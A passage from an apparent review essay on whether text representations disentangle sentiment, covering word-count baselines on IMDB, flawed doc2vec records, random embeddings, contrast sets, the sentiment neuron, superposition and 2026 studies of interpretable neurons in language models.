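Maas and colleagues published word-count scores along with the IMDB collection in 2011. A linear classifier based only on which words occurred in a review labelled 87.80 percent of reviews correctly. Giving more weight to words that are more common in one class raised this to 88.23 percent. Their best score, 88.89 percent, came from adding learned vectors to the word features. They used star ratings to train those vectors, so this score is neither a pure word-count baseline nor a result obtained without labels.

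Counting short phrases as well as single words raises the baseline's accuracy. *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues, 2014) used a weighting devised by Sida Wang and Christopher Manning. The weight of a word or phrase is the logarithm of the ratio of its average count in positive training reviews to its average count in negative ones. A word four times as common in positive reviews gets log 4, or about 1.39, and a word equally common in both gets zero. A review's features are the weights of the words and phrases it contains, with zero for all others. A linear classifier scored 88.61 percent with single words, 91.56 percent with pairs of adjacent words added, and 91.87 percent with triples added as well.

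The weighting uses the training labels before the classifier does, which might inflate the baseline's score. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) used unweighted counts with logistic regression in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* and got 88.3 percent with single words and 90.0 percent with word pairs.

| Input to the linear classifier | Accuracy | Source |
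|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | 87.80% | Maas and colleagues |
| Word counts | 88.3% | Arora and colleagues |
| Words, weighted by class | 88.61% | Mesnil and colleagues |
| SAVAE vectors | 89.05% | Holmer and Marfurt |
| doc2vec vectors | 89.89% | Holmer and Marfurt |
| Counts of words and pairs | 90.0% | Arora and colleagues |
| Words, pairs and triples, weighted by class | 91.87% | Mesnil and colleagues |

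These groups split texts into words, chose vocabularies and tuned classifiers differently, so gaps of less than a point between rows mean little. NVDM and SAVAE did about as well as single words, and doc2vec did slightly better, but all three did clearly worse than weighted phrases.

Word counts are not a disentangled representation. The count of "terrible" depends on the reviewer's opinion, but also on the length of the review and on whether the film is about a terrible event. Evidence of sentiment is spread over thousands of counts, each of which also varies with other factors. Yet a linear classifier on these counts labels about 88 percent of reviews correctly. So premise 5 is false for this collection, at least if "low" means noticeably below 89 percent. A score of 89 percent should therefore barely change anyone's confidence that an encoder has disentangled sentiment.

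### The first doc2vec score

Much of the sentiment test's popularity comes from a strong result for doc2vec. In 2014, Le and Mikolov reported an error rate of 7.42 percent on the IMDB reviews, or 92.58 percent accuracy. The best earlier result in their comparison was 91.22 percent, from Wang and Manning's classifier on words and word pairs. Vectors learned without labels appeared to outperform phrase counts.

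Le and Mikolov classified the reviews with a neural network rather than a linear probe. The network had a hidden layer of 50 units, and its input for each review was two vectors of 400 numbers joined together, one from each version of doc2vec. They say in a footnote that it did better than a linear classifier. They were also stricter than Holmer and Marfurt about the test reviews. Le and Mikolov describe learning the word vectors from 75,000 reviews and then fitting vectors for the test reviews with everything else frozen, although Holmer and Marfurt cite them for learning vectors on all the reviews together.

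Mesnil and colleagues, including Mikolov himself, tried to reproduce the result a few months later. Their version of doc2vec, with a linear classifier, scored 88.73 percent. On Quoc Le's suggestion, they changed how the model approximates the softmax. This produced 92.6 percent, but only if they left the training and test data unshuffled, and they concluded that the result was invalid. They don't say how the order of the data could raise the score. A plausible explanation is that the files list positive and negative reviews in separate blocks. If reviews processed around the same time end up with slightly similar vectors, a classifier can infer a review's position in the file, and therefore its label, from its vector.

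In *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors*, Dai, Olah and Le (2015) called the original sentiment result encouraging but "rather narrow". They moved on to other tasks, such as judging which of two Wikipedia articles is more similar to a third.

A second false record came from mismatched reviews. In 2019, Tan Thongtan and Tanasanee Phienthrakul reported 97.42 percent accuracy for a linear classifier on document vectors joined to phrase counts, higher than any large pretrained language model had achieved on the collection. Zhang and Arefyev (2022), in *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited*, found that the vectors and the counts came from two files that listed the reviews in different orders. Both files had the same blocks, so the program usually joined the vector of one positive test review to the counts of another. Most reviews are easy to classify, so a hard review was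 usually paired with an easy one, whose stronger score outweighed its own. With the files correctly matched, accuracy was 93.68 percent. When Zhang and Arefyev deliberately mismatched reviews within each class, it rose to 97.43 percent.

### What the vectors add

The best reply on behalf of the document vectors is that they are small. Holmer and Marfurt's encoders replaced 10,000 word counts with 100 numbers, and a linear classifier lost nothing by it. To see what this involves, suppose that the encoder is linear, so that h = Ax for a list of word counts x. Then

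w · h = (Aᵀw) · x,

and every probe on h is also a linear classifier on the counts. But the probe can choose only from a family of count weights with 100 dimensions out of 10,000. A random family of that size would on average preserve 1 percent of the squared length of any given list of weights. The training must have favoured directions in which sentiment varies, although it had no labels to guide it.

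Maas and colleagues tested three kinds of 50-number vectors learned without labels. Their own model scored 87.30 percent. Latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of word counts by standard matrix algebra, scored 83.96 percent. Vectors from latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model, scored 67.42 percent. The probe can therefore be used to distinguish an encoder that kept sentiment from one that mostly discarded it, but not to determine whether an encoder that kept sentiment also separated it from everything else.

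Learned vectors can also outperform the word counts they summarise, because what a probe learns about one word applies to words with similar vectors. Take four words with two-number vectors: "great" (1, 0.2), "superb" (0.9, 0.1), "dull" (−1, 0.1) and "plot" (0, 1). Summing the word vectors for a review that contains "great" twice and "plot" once gives (2, 1.4), which a probe with weights (1, 0) scores as 2. This probe is equivalent to a classifier on the counts that gives the four words weights of 1, 0.9, −1 and 0. If "superb" never occurs in a labelled review, a penalised classifier trained on the counts leaves its weight at zero, whereas the probe gives it 0.9. The vectors for "superb" and "great" are similar because the two words occur in similar contexts in the unlabelled reviews.

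*Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams for Sentiment Classification* (2015) extended doc2vec by training each review's vector to predict phrases as well as single words. Thongtan and Phienthrakul then replaced the dot product v_d · v_w in the loss with a multiple of the vectors' cosine similarity. Zhang and Arefyev found that these vectors alone scored 93.13 percent, while weighted phrase counts scored 91.29 percent. The difference is 460 reviews, far more than sampling error would explain. Since the vectors are learned from the phrases in each review, they presumably contain little information that a complete list of those phrases would not, but they make that information easier to use.

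The difference should be largest when labels are scarce. Zhang and Arefyev found that phrase counts did significantly worse than the document vectors at every training set size they tried, from 10 labelled reviews to 20,000. With only 10 or 20, the document vectors also beat RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same labels. They note that this comparison favours the document vectors, which were trained on IMDB reviews, including the test texts, while RoBERTa was pretrained on general text.

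Giving the classifier both the counts and the vectors also shows how much the vectors add. Adding Maas and colleagues' unlabelled vectors to word features raised accuracy from 87.80 to 88.28 percent. Combining Mesnil and colleagues' doc2vec classifier with their phrase classifier raised it from 91.87 to 92.39 percent. Zhang and Arefyev's corrected combination, at 93.68 percent, was 2.4 points better than the counts alone but only 0.55 points better than the vectors alone. These gains suggest that document vectors do more than compress the counts. Training on unlabelled reviews gathered evidence about sentiment from many words into fewer numbers. But the vectors can help without separating sentiment from genre. In the example, the vector for a third word like "heartwarming" could mix praise with family films and still help the probe.

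### Embeddings with random vectors

Arora and colleagues prove that a text embedding can nearly match phrase counts without any training. They give each word a random vector of d numbers, each 1/√d or −1/√d, and represent a text as the sum of its words' vectors. For word pairs, they multiply the two words' vectors coordinate by coordinate, rescale the result, and sum over all the pairs in the text. A simple recurrent network can compute these sums in one pass through the text.

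The proof has three steps.

1. If d is large enough, then with high probability the embedding changes the distance between any two texts' count vectors by at most a factor of 1 ± ε. It follows that it also roughly preserves the products between count vectors.
2. A linear classifier with an L2 penalty has weights that are a combination of its training texts. Its score for a new text therefore depends only on products between that text and the training texts.
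3. Because the embedding roughly preserves those products, the classifier can work almost as well on the embeddings as on the counts.

If w₀ is the best linear classifier on the counts and ŵ is the one fitted to the embeddings of m labelled texts, then with high probability

loss(ŵ) ≤ loss(w₀) + O(‖w₀‖ √(ε + (1/m) log(1/δ))),

where ‖w₀‖ is the length of the weight vector and δ is a permitted probability of failure. The required d grows in proportion to T/ε², where T is the number of words in the longest text, times a logarithmic factor.

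This is a serious difficulty for inferring disentanglement from a high score, because random word vectors contain no information about word similarity or sentiment. It doesn't explain the success of vectors with only 100 numbers, however. Le and Mikolov put the average IMDB review at about 230 words. Even with T = 230 and ε = 0.1, T/ε² is 23,000, more than the 10,000 counts that the embedding would replace. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, random embeddings approached the accuracy of the counts on IMDB as d grew. Embeddings built from trained word vectors reached similar accuracy with far fewer dimensions and, for single words, did better than the counts. These trained embeddings scored between 89.2 and 89.6 percent with vectors of 1,600 to 4,800 numbers, while Radford and colleagues' byte-level model scored 92.2 percent in the same comparison.

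Arora and colleagues also tried to recover the list of words in a review from the sum of its word vectors. With enough dimensions, they could do so almost perfectly, which means that such a sum is close to a compressed copy of the word counts. Trained vectors needed only half as many dimensions as random ones, but they did worse than random vectors on lists of words picked at random. Trained vectors do better on real reviews because the words in a review tend to occur together.

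Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, randomised a different part of the encoder, keeping trained word vectors but combining them with random, untrained weights. Their simplest method multiplies each word vector by a random matrix, which expands it from 300 numbers to 4,096, and then pools the results over the sentence, for example by averaging. Another uses an echo state network, a recurrent network with random weights that retains some information about word order. They fitted logistic regression to the resulting sentence vectors and compared them with those from two well-known trained encoders. SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences in books, and InferSent was trained on labelled pairs of sentences, though not on sentiment labels.

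| Encoder | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Detecting swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors, 300 numbers | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Random matrix | 81.8% | 49.8% |
| Echo state network | 83.0% | 62.9% |
| SkipThought | 82.9% | 69.4% |
| InferSent | 83.5% | 57.3% |

On the Treebank's film-review sentences, SkipThought did no better after a month of training than an untrained network, though Wieting and Kiela point out that it used older word vectors. Over ten tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points, while SkipThought trailed it by 0.4. The last column is for a task in which the probe has to detect whether someone has swapped two adjacent words. SkipThought was clearly better than the random encoders on this task, so training had taught it something about word order that the sentiment scores didn't show.

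Wieting and Kiela conclude that much of the power of sentence encoders comes from the word vectors. An untrained encoder is therefore a fair control for a sentiment probe only if the researcher states which parts are untrained. If the word vectors are still trained, comparing the probe's results against this control measures what the trained encoder adds to them. Measuring the contribution of all the training requires randomising the word vectors too.

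### Negation and other hard cases

Holmer and Marfurt attribute their probes' remaining errors to word order. They write that the word "not" can reverse the sentiment of a statement, and that their document vectors either ignore such structure or, in SAVAE and doc2vec, are designed to leave it to another part of the model.

A linear classifier on single-word counts cannot handle negation. Given the one-line reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", it can classify at most three correctly. Adding "not" to "good" should lower the score, which requires a negative weight for "not", but adding it to "bad" should raise the score, which requires a positive one. For the same reason, no linear classifier could identify product type in the multiplied code. Adding word pairs solves the problem because "not good" and "not bad" then have their own weights.

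The phrase baselines roughly show how much this matters for whole reviews. Adding pairs to single words improved accuracy by 3.0 points for Mesnil and colleagues and by 1.7 for Arora and colleagues. Some of that improvement must come from expressions unrelated to negation, such as "must see". Triples added only 0.3 points more for Mesnil and colleagues and none for Arora and colleagues. So local word order explains some of the single-word classifier's errors, but most remain when the classifier can use short phrases.

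Mesnil and colleagues print some of the reviews that their classifiers got wrong. One negative review calls Leslie Nielsen a very talented actor, then says he made a huge mistake by doing the film. Another praises the music and says that without it the film would deserve two out of ten, not five. Both reviews are mixed, and a classifier that adds up praise and complaints can easily get the balance wrong. The printed part of a positive review says only which novel the film is based on and who directed an earlier version, and no encoder can help if the rest of the review also gives no sign of its label.

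Such reviews limit the accuracy a model can reach on IMDB, and by 2022 models were already fairly close to that limit. In Zhang and Arefyev's experiments, RoBERTa fine-tuned on the labels scored 95.79 percent, which leaves about 1,050 errors in 25,000 reviews. At that level, which reviews a model gets right can matter more than another point of accuracy.

### Edited reviews and contrast sets

One way to make word counts less useful is to rewrite texts so that the label changes and almost everything else stays the same. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied this to film reviews. People made small edits that turned positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa, while keeping the film, the genre and most of the wording. Suppose a classifier on word counts gives a favourable review of a family comedy a score of 3, of which 2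 comes from words like "family" and "funny". If replacing "I loved it" with "I hated it" lowers the score by 2, to 1, the classifier still outputs "positive".

The same paper applied the method to natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs was right on 90.4 percent of ordinary test pairs. Its accuracy fell to 54.3 percent when people had rewritten the premise to change the answer, and to 74.3 percent when they had rewritten the hypothesis. One reason is that a model can often guess the answer in the ordinary data from the hypothesis alone. A network given only the hypothesis still scored 69 percent on the ordinary test set.

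Models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs were 55.4 percent accurate on the edited test pairs. Training on the same number of pairs, but with a mixture of original and edited ones, raised this to 67.1 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.8 to 73.5 percent. These are 2019 models, and models have improved enormously since then. Testing a linear probe on edited reviews could likewise reveal a reliance on genre that ordinary test reviews hide.

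*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) turned the idea into a stricter score. A contrast set is a group of texts close to an original text, each with its correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it classifies every text correctly. In the negation example, "good" and "not good" form one contrast set, and "bad" and "not bad" form another. A linear classifier on single words can reach 75 percent accuracy on the four reviews, but it can be consistent on at most one of the two sets because they require opposite weights for "not".

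Edited reviews could also be used to test disentanglement more directly than a probe score does. The definitions of disentanglement ask what happens to a vector when one factor changes and the others don't, and an original review x and its edited version x′ come close to meeting that condition. One would encode both and compute

Δh = f(x′) − f(x)

for many pairs, always subtracting the negative version from the positive one. If sentiment has a unit of its own, only that unit should change. If it has a fixed direction, the differences should all be roughly parallel, whatever the genre. If the vectors resemble the multiplied code, part of the difference will reverse between one kind of film and another. A probe can classify every pair correctly in all three cases, so the differences contain evidence that its accuracy leaves out.

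This works only if the edits change nothing but sentiment. People who rewrite a review may also make it shorter, blunter or more formulaic, and Δh would include those changes. The 2019 paper therefore trained classifiers to tell original texts from revised ones. Including equal numbers of edits in each direction would help, because traces of the editing would then tend to cancel in the average difference. Edits that change only the genre would still be needed to test whether the sentiment direction stays fixed when other factors vary.

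## Does sentiment get features of its own?

A probe that reads a whole vector can score equally well whether sentiment is encoded in one unit or spread across all of them. Unit-level disentanglement is stricter, because each unit must respond to only one factor. A factor can still occupy many units, so Eastwood and Williams separately score completeness, the degree to which a single unit captures a factor. Much of the evidence about sentiment comes from two studies. A 2011 experiment on Amazon reviews mainly concerns disentanglement, and the 2017 discovery of the "sentiment neuron" mainly concerns completeness.

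### Training on one product and testing on another

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, wanted a classifier that works on products that have no labelled reviews. This is difficult because people praise different products in different words. They call kitchen appliances "reliable" or "sturdy" and DVDs "thrilling" or "hilarious", so a classifier trained on one kind of review has no useful weights for much of the praise in the other.

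Their main benchmark covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each product type has 1,600 labelled reviews for training, 400 for testing and several thousand unlabelled reviews. Each review is represented as a list of 5,000 zeros and ones, showing which of the 5,000 most frequent words and word pairs it contains. The encoder is a denoising autoencoder with 5,000 units, trained on the text of all four product types. Heavy corruption, in which each term in a review had an 80 percent chance of being deleted, usually worked best.

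Glorot and colleagues then trained a linear support vector machine, which differs from logistic regression mainly in how it measures error, on the encoded reviews of one product type and tested it on another. Across the twelve possible combinations, the average error was 16.7 percent with the encoder, compared with 24.3 percent for the same kind of classifier on the raw terms and 21.3 percent for an earlier method that aligns the vocabularies of two product types. The encoder gave the best result in eleven of the twelve combinations. For every product type, training on the encoded reviews of at least one other type gave a better classifier than training on the raw terms of the product's own reviews.

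This experiment is more informative than an ordinary sentiment probe because it includes a word-count baseline and uses different kinds of text for training and testing. The low transfer error suggests that the encoder's sentiment direction is similar for different products, unlike in the multiplied code.

The labels did have some influence on the encoder, though they never adjusted its weights. Glorot and colleagues tried various noise levels, layer sizes, penalties and learning rates, with 420 possible combinations for a one-layer encoder, and kept the settings with the lowest error on labelled validation reviews. The 2011 result is therefore better evidence that training on text can produce such an encoder than that it usually does, especially since Locatello and colleagues later found that such settings matter a great deal on images. But the validation reviews came from the same product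 type as the training reviews, so the selection did not directly reward transfer.

Glorot and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger collection of more than 340,000 reviews of 22 product types:

| Classifier | Average transfer error |
|---|---|
| Linear, on raw terms | 14.5% |
| Neural network trained only on labelled reviews | 13.9% |
| Linear, on a one-layer encoder | 11.5% |
| Linear, on a three-layer encoder | 10.9% |

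These errors are lower partly because most of the reviews are positive, so always answering "positive" would give an average error of about 19 percent. The neural network's results show that a nonlinear classifier is not enough by itself and that most of the improvement comes from the unlabelled text.

### Product type also became easier to recognise

An encoder could make sentiment transfer between products either by separating sentiment from product type or by discarding product type. Earlier theory seemed to favour discarding it. Shai Ben-David and others had proved an upper bound on transfer error that grows with the A-distance, a measure of how much two kinds of data differ. They suggested that a representation should transfer well if a classifier cannot easily tell the two kinds apart.

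Nobody can compute the exact A-distance in practice, so Glorot and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell two product types apart and measured its error ε on unseen reviews. Their substitute, the proxy A-distance, is

d = 2(1 − 2ε).

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it never errs, d is 2. Cutting its error from 10 to 5 percent would raise d from 1.6 to 1.8.

To their surprise, the distance was larger for the encoded reviews than for the raw terms. The encoder had made product type easier to recognise and sentiment easier to transfer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can be far above the actual error. In the plain code, (s, p), the distance between books and kettles is at its maximum of 2, but a sentiment probe transfers perfectly because it can ignore the second unit.

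The larger distance rules out the explanation that the encoder kept only sentiment, which a sentiment score alone can't rule out. But it doesn't establish unit-level disentanglement. The rotated code also has a distance of 2 and perfect transfer, even though both of its units respond to both factors.

Glorot and colleagues therefore looked at individual units. They trained classifiers on eleven tasks with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Six tasks were to distinguish between two product types. The other five were to classify sentiment, one for each of the four product types and one for all four together. For each unit, they counted how many tasks of each kind used it with a nonzero weight. If disentanglement were complete, no unit would have a nonzero weight in both kinds of task.

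Raw terms should often fail this test. "Sturdy" is praise, but it also suggests that the review is about a kitchen appliance rather than a DVD. Glorot and colleagues found much less of this overlap among the encoder's units than among the raw terms, though some remained. Bengio cited this experiment in 2013 as evidence of disentanglement.

The test has weaknesses. Glorot and colleagues show the overlap only as a coloured histogram, with no summary number and no comparison with chance. If each kind of task had picked 500 of the 5,000 units at random, only about 50 units would appear in both groups, so a small overlap has to be judged against the number of units the classifiers used. The L1 penalty also tends to keep one unit and drop others that carry the same information. A unit that responds to both praise and books may get a weight only in the sentiment tasks, because another unit is a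 clearer sign of books. Like the Eastwood–Williams scores, the test measures how useful a unit is for prediction, which is not quite the same as what it responds to. Still, this is one of the few experiments on sentiment in real reviews that checks a second factor.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit by accident. They spent about a month training their byte-level model, a recurrent network that updates its state of 4,096 numbers after each byte. When they fitted probes with an L1 penalty and inspected the weights, one unit stood out.

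After the network had read each IMDB review, the values of this unit formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on the unit classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a probe on all 4,096 units, a difference of 145 reviews out of 25,000. The unit alone also did slightly better than the weighted phrase counts of Mesnil and colleagues. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains. They also plotted its value through six reviews and described it as a running estimate of local sentiment, which changes as the review moves between praise and complaint.

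To find out whether the network uses the unit, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. With the value at 1, the network praised a hammock and a pair of trousers. With the value at −1, it wrote about a blank package and a waste of money. A probe can't provide this kind of evidence, but the demonstration is informal. They print a handful of random samples and don't count how many have the intended sentiment, and one of the negative samples begins by calling the product a great little item.

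The other results show how much the unit's success depends on the training text. The table gives the accuracy of a probe on the full state beside that of the best competing system in Radford and colleagues' comparison.

| Task | Byte-level model | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (MR) | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Sentiment of product-review sentences (CR) | 91.4% | 86.3% |
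| Subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ) | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Polarity of opinions in news text (MPQA) | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 75.0% | 77.4% |

The model did best on reviews, though Radford and colleagues note that the product reviews almost certainly overlap with the training text, which may have helped. Its scores for how closely two image descriptions are related had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 for the best competitor. The MPQA result is the most informative because that task also involves judging whether an opinion is positive or negative, and the model had no advantage on it. The model had learned the sentiment of reviews and much less about opinions in general, which fits the prediction that a factor becomes linear to the extent that it helps to predict the training corpus.

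Intensity was also harder to predict than polarity. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the model's probe beat every earlier system at telling positive from negative, but when classifying sentiment into five grades it scored 52.9 percent, below the record of 53.6.

On Yelp reviews, the model scored 95.22 percent, between a linear classifier on single words (93.66 percent) and one on the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words (95.64 percent). Radford and colleagues suggest several reasons why more labels helped so little. Yelp reviews are about businesses, so hospitality and location matter, unlike in Amazon product reviews. A model that predicts the next byte also tends to represent mainly the last few sentences, and more labels eventually stop improving a linear probe on a fixed vector.

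Explaining why sentiment is linear doesn't explain why it would have its own unit. Roeder and colleagues showed that two models can make the same predictions even though only one has a sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues suggest that the unit may result from the network's architecture. At each step, the network multiplies every unit of its state by that unit's own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old value remains. If sentiment has its own unit, a single gate near 1 can preserve it for hundreds of bytes, whereas the network would have to coordinate many gates if sentiment were spread over many units.

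### Deleting the unit

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether the sentiment unit was as important as it seemed. They fitted probes to all the units in Radford and colleagues' trained network, to all except the sentiment unit, and to the sentiment unit alone.

| Units given to the probe | Treebank | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
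| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

On the Treebank, deleting the unit helped the probe classify only about two more test sentences correctly. On the other collections, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The remaining units therefore contain nearly all the information about sentiment that a linear probe can use.

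Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and fitted a probe to each. Most of these probes did better than the sentiment unit alone, whose score was in the lower tail of their distribution. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4 percent chance of including the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain the result.

A probe can be accurate even when each unit it uses is a weak predictor. Suppose each unit's value is normally distributed around a different average in each class. If a threshold on one unit is right 88.5 percent of the time, a probe on 100 units with independent errors can match it even if a threshold on any one of them is right only about 55 percent of the time, because combining the units averages out their errors. Real units don't have independent errors, so the calculation only shows that the result is unsurprising. The comparison also slightly favors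 the probe, since a probe on 100 units has 101 adjustable numbers and a threshold on the sentiment unit has one.

The experiment refutes the claim that the unit holds nearly all the information about sentiment. Radford and colleagues inferred this from the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 percent, but the gap measures only how little the other units add once the sentiment unit is available. Those units could also contain the same information, and Donnelly and Roegiest found that they mostly do. In Eastwood and Williams's terms, the representation is far from complete for sentiment.

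The unit is still highly predictive. On IMDB, a probe using it alone scored within one point of a probe using the full state. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a new network and again found a single strongly predictive unit, though with the opposite sign, so the finding is not a fluke of one training run. Their result from removing the unit is consistent with the generated reviews, because they removed it only from the probe's input and refitted the probe, leaving the network unchanged. Ablating the unit inside the network during generation might show that the network relies on it, even though other units carry the same information.

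Donnelly and Roegiest also tested the whole state, not just the sentiment unit. They added a word of praise or complaint to the end of every test text and compared two representations, the network's final state and the average of its states over the text.

| Test texts | Final state | Average state |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank, unchanged | 91.76% | 88.03% |
| Treebank, with "Wonderful" added | 52.17% | 89.13% |
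| Treebank, with "Terrible" added | 72.16% | 89.02% |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| IMDB, with one positive word added | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| IMDB, with ten positive words added | 50.30% | 89.73% |

One word at the end of a sentence was enough to reduce the accuracy of the probe on the final state to near chance. A reader would probably take "Wonderful" after a string of complaints as sarcasm. The final state seems to track the tone of the last few words more than the overall verdict of the text, as expected of a network trained to predict the next byte. The two usually agree in ordinary reviews, so results on the standard test set don't show which one the final state tracks.

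Neither study tested whether the sentiment unit responds only to sentiment. A threshold on the unit's value can classify 92 percent of reviews correctly even if that value also varies with genre, length or formality. Showing that the unit is disentangled would require changing those properties while holding sentiment fixed and checking that the unit's value stays the same. The 2011 study did at least look for units that served two factors.

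### Why a single unit may mix concepts

By 2022, many researchers had come to think that clean units like the sentiment neuron were exceptions. Units often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave an influential explanation. A network may need to represent more features than it has units. The paper uses "feature" loosely for a property of the input that a network represents, similar to a factor of variation but usually narrower. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

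A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features that use these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one is present, others also look slightly present.

In one example, a small network has to compress five features into two units and then recover them. When the features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

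The pentagon shows both how superposition works and how it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, then multiplying the compressed vector by each of the five directions gives

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the products are

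(0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5),

and the same procedure leaves only feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is independently present 10 percent of the time, two or more occur together in about 8 percent of inputs. If each is present half the time, this happens in 81 percent, and the scheme becomes useless.

When feature 1 points along the first unit, that unit's values for the five features are the five products in the first list. The unit responds to all five features, so anyone who inspected it alone would call it polysemantic. But a threshold of 0.6 on that unit separates feature 1 from each of the others, as long as only one feature is present at a time. Linear probes can therefore be accurate under superposition, even when no feature has a unit to itself.

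Mixed units alone are not evidence of superposition. The rotated code has enough units to give each of its two factors its own, yet each unit mixes both. Elhage and colleagues say there is reason for features to line up with units only if the network has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture treats individual units differently from other directions. The gates in Radford and colleagues' network do this, as does the function max(0, t) that Glorot and colleagues applied to each unit. A doc2vec vector has no privileged basis, because rotating all the vectors leaves the training loss unchanged.

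Overall sentiment is also an unusual feature because nearly every review expresses it. In the small network, features that are often present and important get their own dimensions, while rare ones share them. That would make sentiment a good candidate for its own unit in a model trained only on reviews, and a weaker one in a model trained on general text, where most passages are not evaluations. Rarer properties, such as a complaint about late delivery, would probably share units with unrelated ones.

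### Neurons in current language models

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on single units too early. They studied transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for every word, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Part of each layer is a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the residual stream, then multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

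In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most of these neurons have one understandable job. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related ones, and between 2 and 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

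Cammarata thinks that much of what looked like arbitrary mixing was neurons coming to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these concepts were unrelated. Cammarata also disputes a well-known example from an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. On a second look, no later part of the network used that combination of neurons.

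The 90 percent depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact number. The change since 2023 is too large to come from a slightly different threshold, but the models and tools have also changed, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

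*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, studied another Qwen model, which sends each word to a few of many specialised MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the others. Using short descriptions of neurons, it was possible to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was easy because the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

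In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

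Whether we classify a neuron by its inputs or its output matters for sentiment. A neuron might fire on "sturdy" in a review of a pan and on "hilarious" in a review of a film, and push the residual stream in the same direction each time. It would be a sentiment neuron based on its output, even though its inputs would look like a mixture of kitchenware and comedy.

Their other results resemble those of Donnelly and Roegiest. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels, just as the sentiment unit alone did worse than a probe on the full state.

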